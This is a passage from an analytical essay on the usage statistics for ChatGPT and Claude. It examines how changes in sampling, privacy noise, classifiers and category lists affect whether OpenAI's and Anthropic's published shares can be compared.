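The sampling rule did change. The paper took one message from each sampled conversation, while Signals samples messages directly. OpenAI says this causes "some variations in reported shares". The effect can be large when some kinds of conversation are much longer than others. For example, if there are 90 quick questions with two messages each and 10 coding sessions with 20 messages each, coding makes up 10% of the conversations but 53% of the messages (200 of 380).

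The paper and Signals both cover July 2024 to June 2025, so readers can see the combined effect by comparing those months. Both use the same prompts and model, so most of any difference should come from the sampling. Some may come from deletions, because OpenAI leaves out conversations that users have deleted, and more will have been deleted by the time of a later sample. A reader who compares June 2025 in the paper with December 2025 in Signals will mistake part of the effect of the new sampling rule for a change in use.

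OpenAI also adds random noise to the published figures to protect privacy. At June 2025 traffic levels, the formulas in its notes imply a standard deviation of roughly 20 messages or fewer in each monthly count of 100,000, or at most about 0.02 percentage points. Sampling error is far larger, at about 0.14 points for a category with 24% of messages, so the noise matters only in small groups, such as one topic in one US state.

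Later releases are less clear about the classifier. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the page for version 3.0, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It does not name the classifying model or mention whether OpenAI revised the earlier months. The accompanying methodology page, *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), refers readers to a data dictionary for the details.

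Anyone who kept the version 1.0 files can test for revisions, because the two versions share 18 months:

- If the old values reappear exactly, OpenAI probably kept its estimates and added new months.
- If they differ by a few tenths of a point in both directions, it probably drew a new sample. Two samples of 100,000 typically differ by about 0.2 points for a category with 24% of messages.
- If one category is higher in nearly every month, the likelier cause is a new classifier or a different population. Averaged over 18 months, a shift of as little as 0.2 points would be hard to put down to chance.

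This test would not detect a new model that OpenAI applied only to new messages, because the values for old months would stay the same. Readers could detect that change only if OpenAI named the classifier used for each value. The shutdown of GPT-5-mini does not prove that OpenAI changed classifiers, because the company could keep running the model for its own use.

### Reading the 2026 updates

OpenAI publishes short articles with its data, and the published prompts help readers judge the articles' claims. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) called multimedia the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages, and linked the growth to an image tool released in April. Chatterji and colleagues had put multimedia at just over 7% in mid-2025, so growth over the year looks small, but the two figures are based on different sampling rules. If the label still has its original definition,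 the 7.8% also includes slides and spreadsheets. A separate figure for image requests would show how much of the growth the new tool could explain.

The title of that article suggests a change over time, but its main evidence compares two settings. People were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to do something at work as outside it. This comparison doesn't depend on continuity with earlier editions, but a claim that people are moving from asking to doing does. In the original study, asking had grown faster than doing. On WildChat, the classifier confused those two more than any other pair and chose "doing" somewhat more often than human labelers did, so a small change in the model or prompt could easily shift the measured balance between them.

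Work activities are even more sensitive to a change of classifier. OpenAI's May update, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), reported that creating written and visual materials was still the leading use at work but had lost share. It also listed content creation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks. Both can be true if they refer to different O*NET activities. But Chatterji and colleagues note that one labeller might file a request for a short story under developing artistic content and another under writing material for artistic purposes. A new classifier could move requests between such similar activities, as may have happened with Anthropic's two debugging tasks.

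Some changes in the series are unrelated to labelling. Signals excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI suggests that technical work is moving there. Technical help could therefore shrink in the published data even if people are coding more with OpenAI's products.

### A list of 53 capabilities

In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026), OpenAI used a different classifier, which sorts messages into 53 categories instead of the paper's 24, and counted how many categories each user had tried. Six months after signing up, users had doubled that number and were sending 50% more messages a day. OpenAI does not name the model, print the prompt or explain why it needed more categories.

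As a separate measure, the new list need not disturb the main series. The measure itself is unusually sensitive to errors, though, because one wrong label is enough to add a capability to a user's total for good. Imagine someone who only ever uses ChatGPT for five things, and who sends 100 messages in the first four weeks and 800 by the end of six months. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of messages and scatters the errors evenly over the other 48 categories. The expected number of false capabilities after *n* messages is:

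48 × [1 − (1 − 0.01/48)ⁿ]

This gives about 1 after 100 messages and 7.4 after 800. The user's apparent total would rise from 6 to more than 12 even if the user found no new uses. Real errors cluster in neighbouring categories, so the effect would be smaller. Most people also probably find new uses over time. OpenAI could reduce this effect by counting a capability only after a user has sent several messages of that kind.

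### Why the companies' shares do not join up

OpenAI's publications differ in what they hold fixed and in what they tell readers:

| Publication | Period | Classifier | Choice | Reason given | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, original paper | May 2024 to June 2025 | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 for quality | Fixed over one window | None | Most prompts, 100,000 labelled public messages |
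| Signals 1.0 | July 2024 to December 2025 | Same prompts, GPT-5-mini | Classifier kept, sampling changed | Consistent labelling | Prompts, months shared with the paper |
| June 2026 article | Accounts opened from October 2025 | 53 categories, no model named | New label set for a new measure | None | Definition of the measure |
| Signals 3.0 | July 2024 to September 2026 | No model named on the data page | Not stated there | None there | Months shared with version 1.0 |

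Chatterji and colleagues cite *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), from Microsoft, and a study of emotional use of ChatGPT by Phang et al. (2025) as precedents for classifying conversations automatically instead of having people read them. But sharing this approach does not make percentages comparable, as OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic shows.

Chatterji and colleagues report that programming made up 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages, and they contrast this with 33% of work-related conversations on Claude. Programming's share of work-related ChatGPT messages could have been well above 4.2%. It must have been lower than the share for all technical help, which was 18% in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later. If both products were measured by work-related use alone, the gap might be as small as two- or threefold instead of eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the difference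 to the users and note that Handa and colleagues counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

The categories for personal use don't match either. OpenAI has its classifier judge whether a message relates to work or employment, so a student's essay should count as non-work. Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use. Together, coursework and personal use made up 54% of Anthropic's February 2026 sample. That total is closer in meaning to ChatGPT's 73% non-work share from June 2025 than the share for personal use alone. The two figures still aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, the samples are eight months apart, and different models did the labelling.

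The companies could remove one of these obstacles by running their classifiers on the same public conversations, starting with the 100,000 labelled WildChat messages. That would measure how differently the classifiers label the same messages. The companies' users would still differ, and a combined figure would need to be weighted by the size of each product. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that in April 2025 ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. A simple average of the three companies' shares would therefore give each Claude or Copilot user at least ten times the influence of a ChatGPT user.
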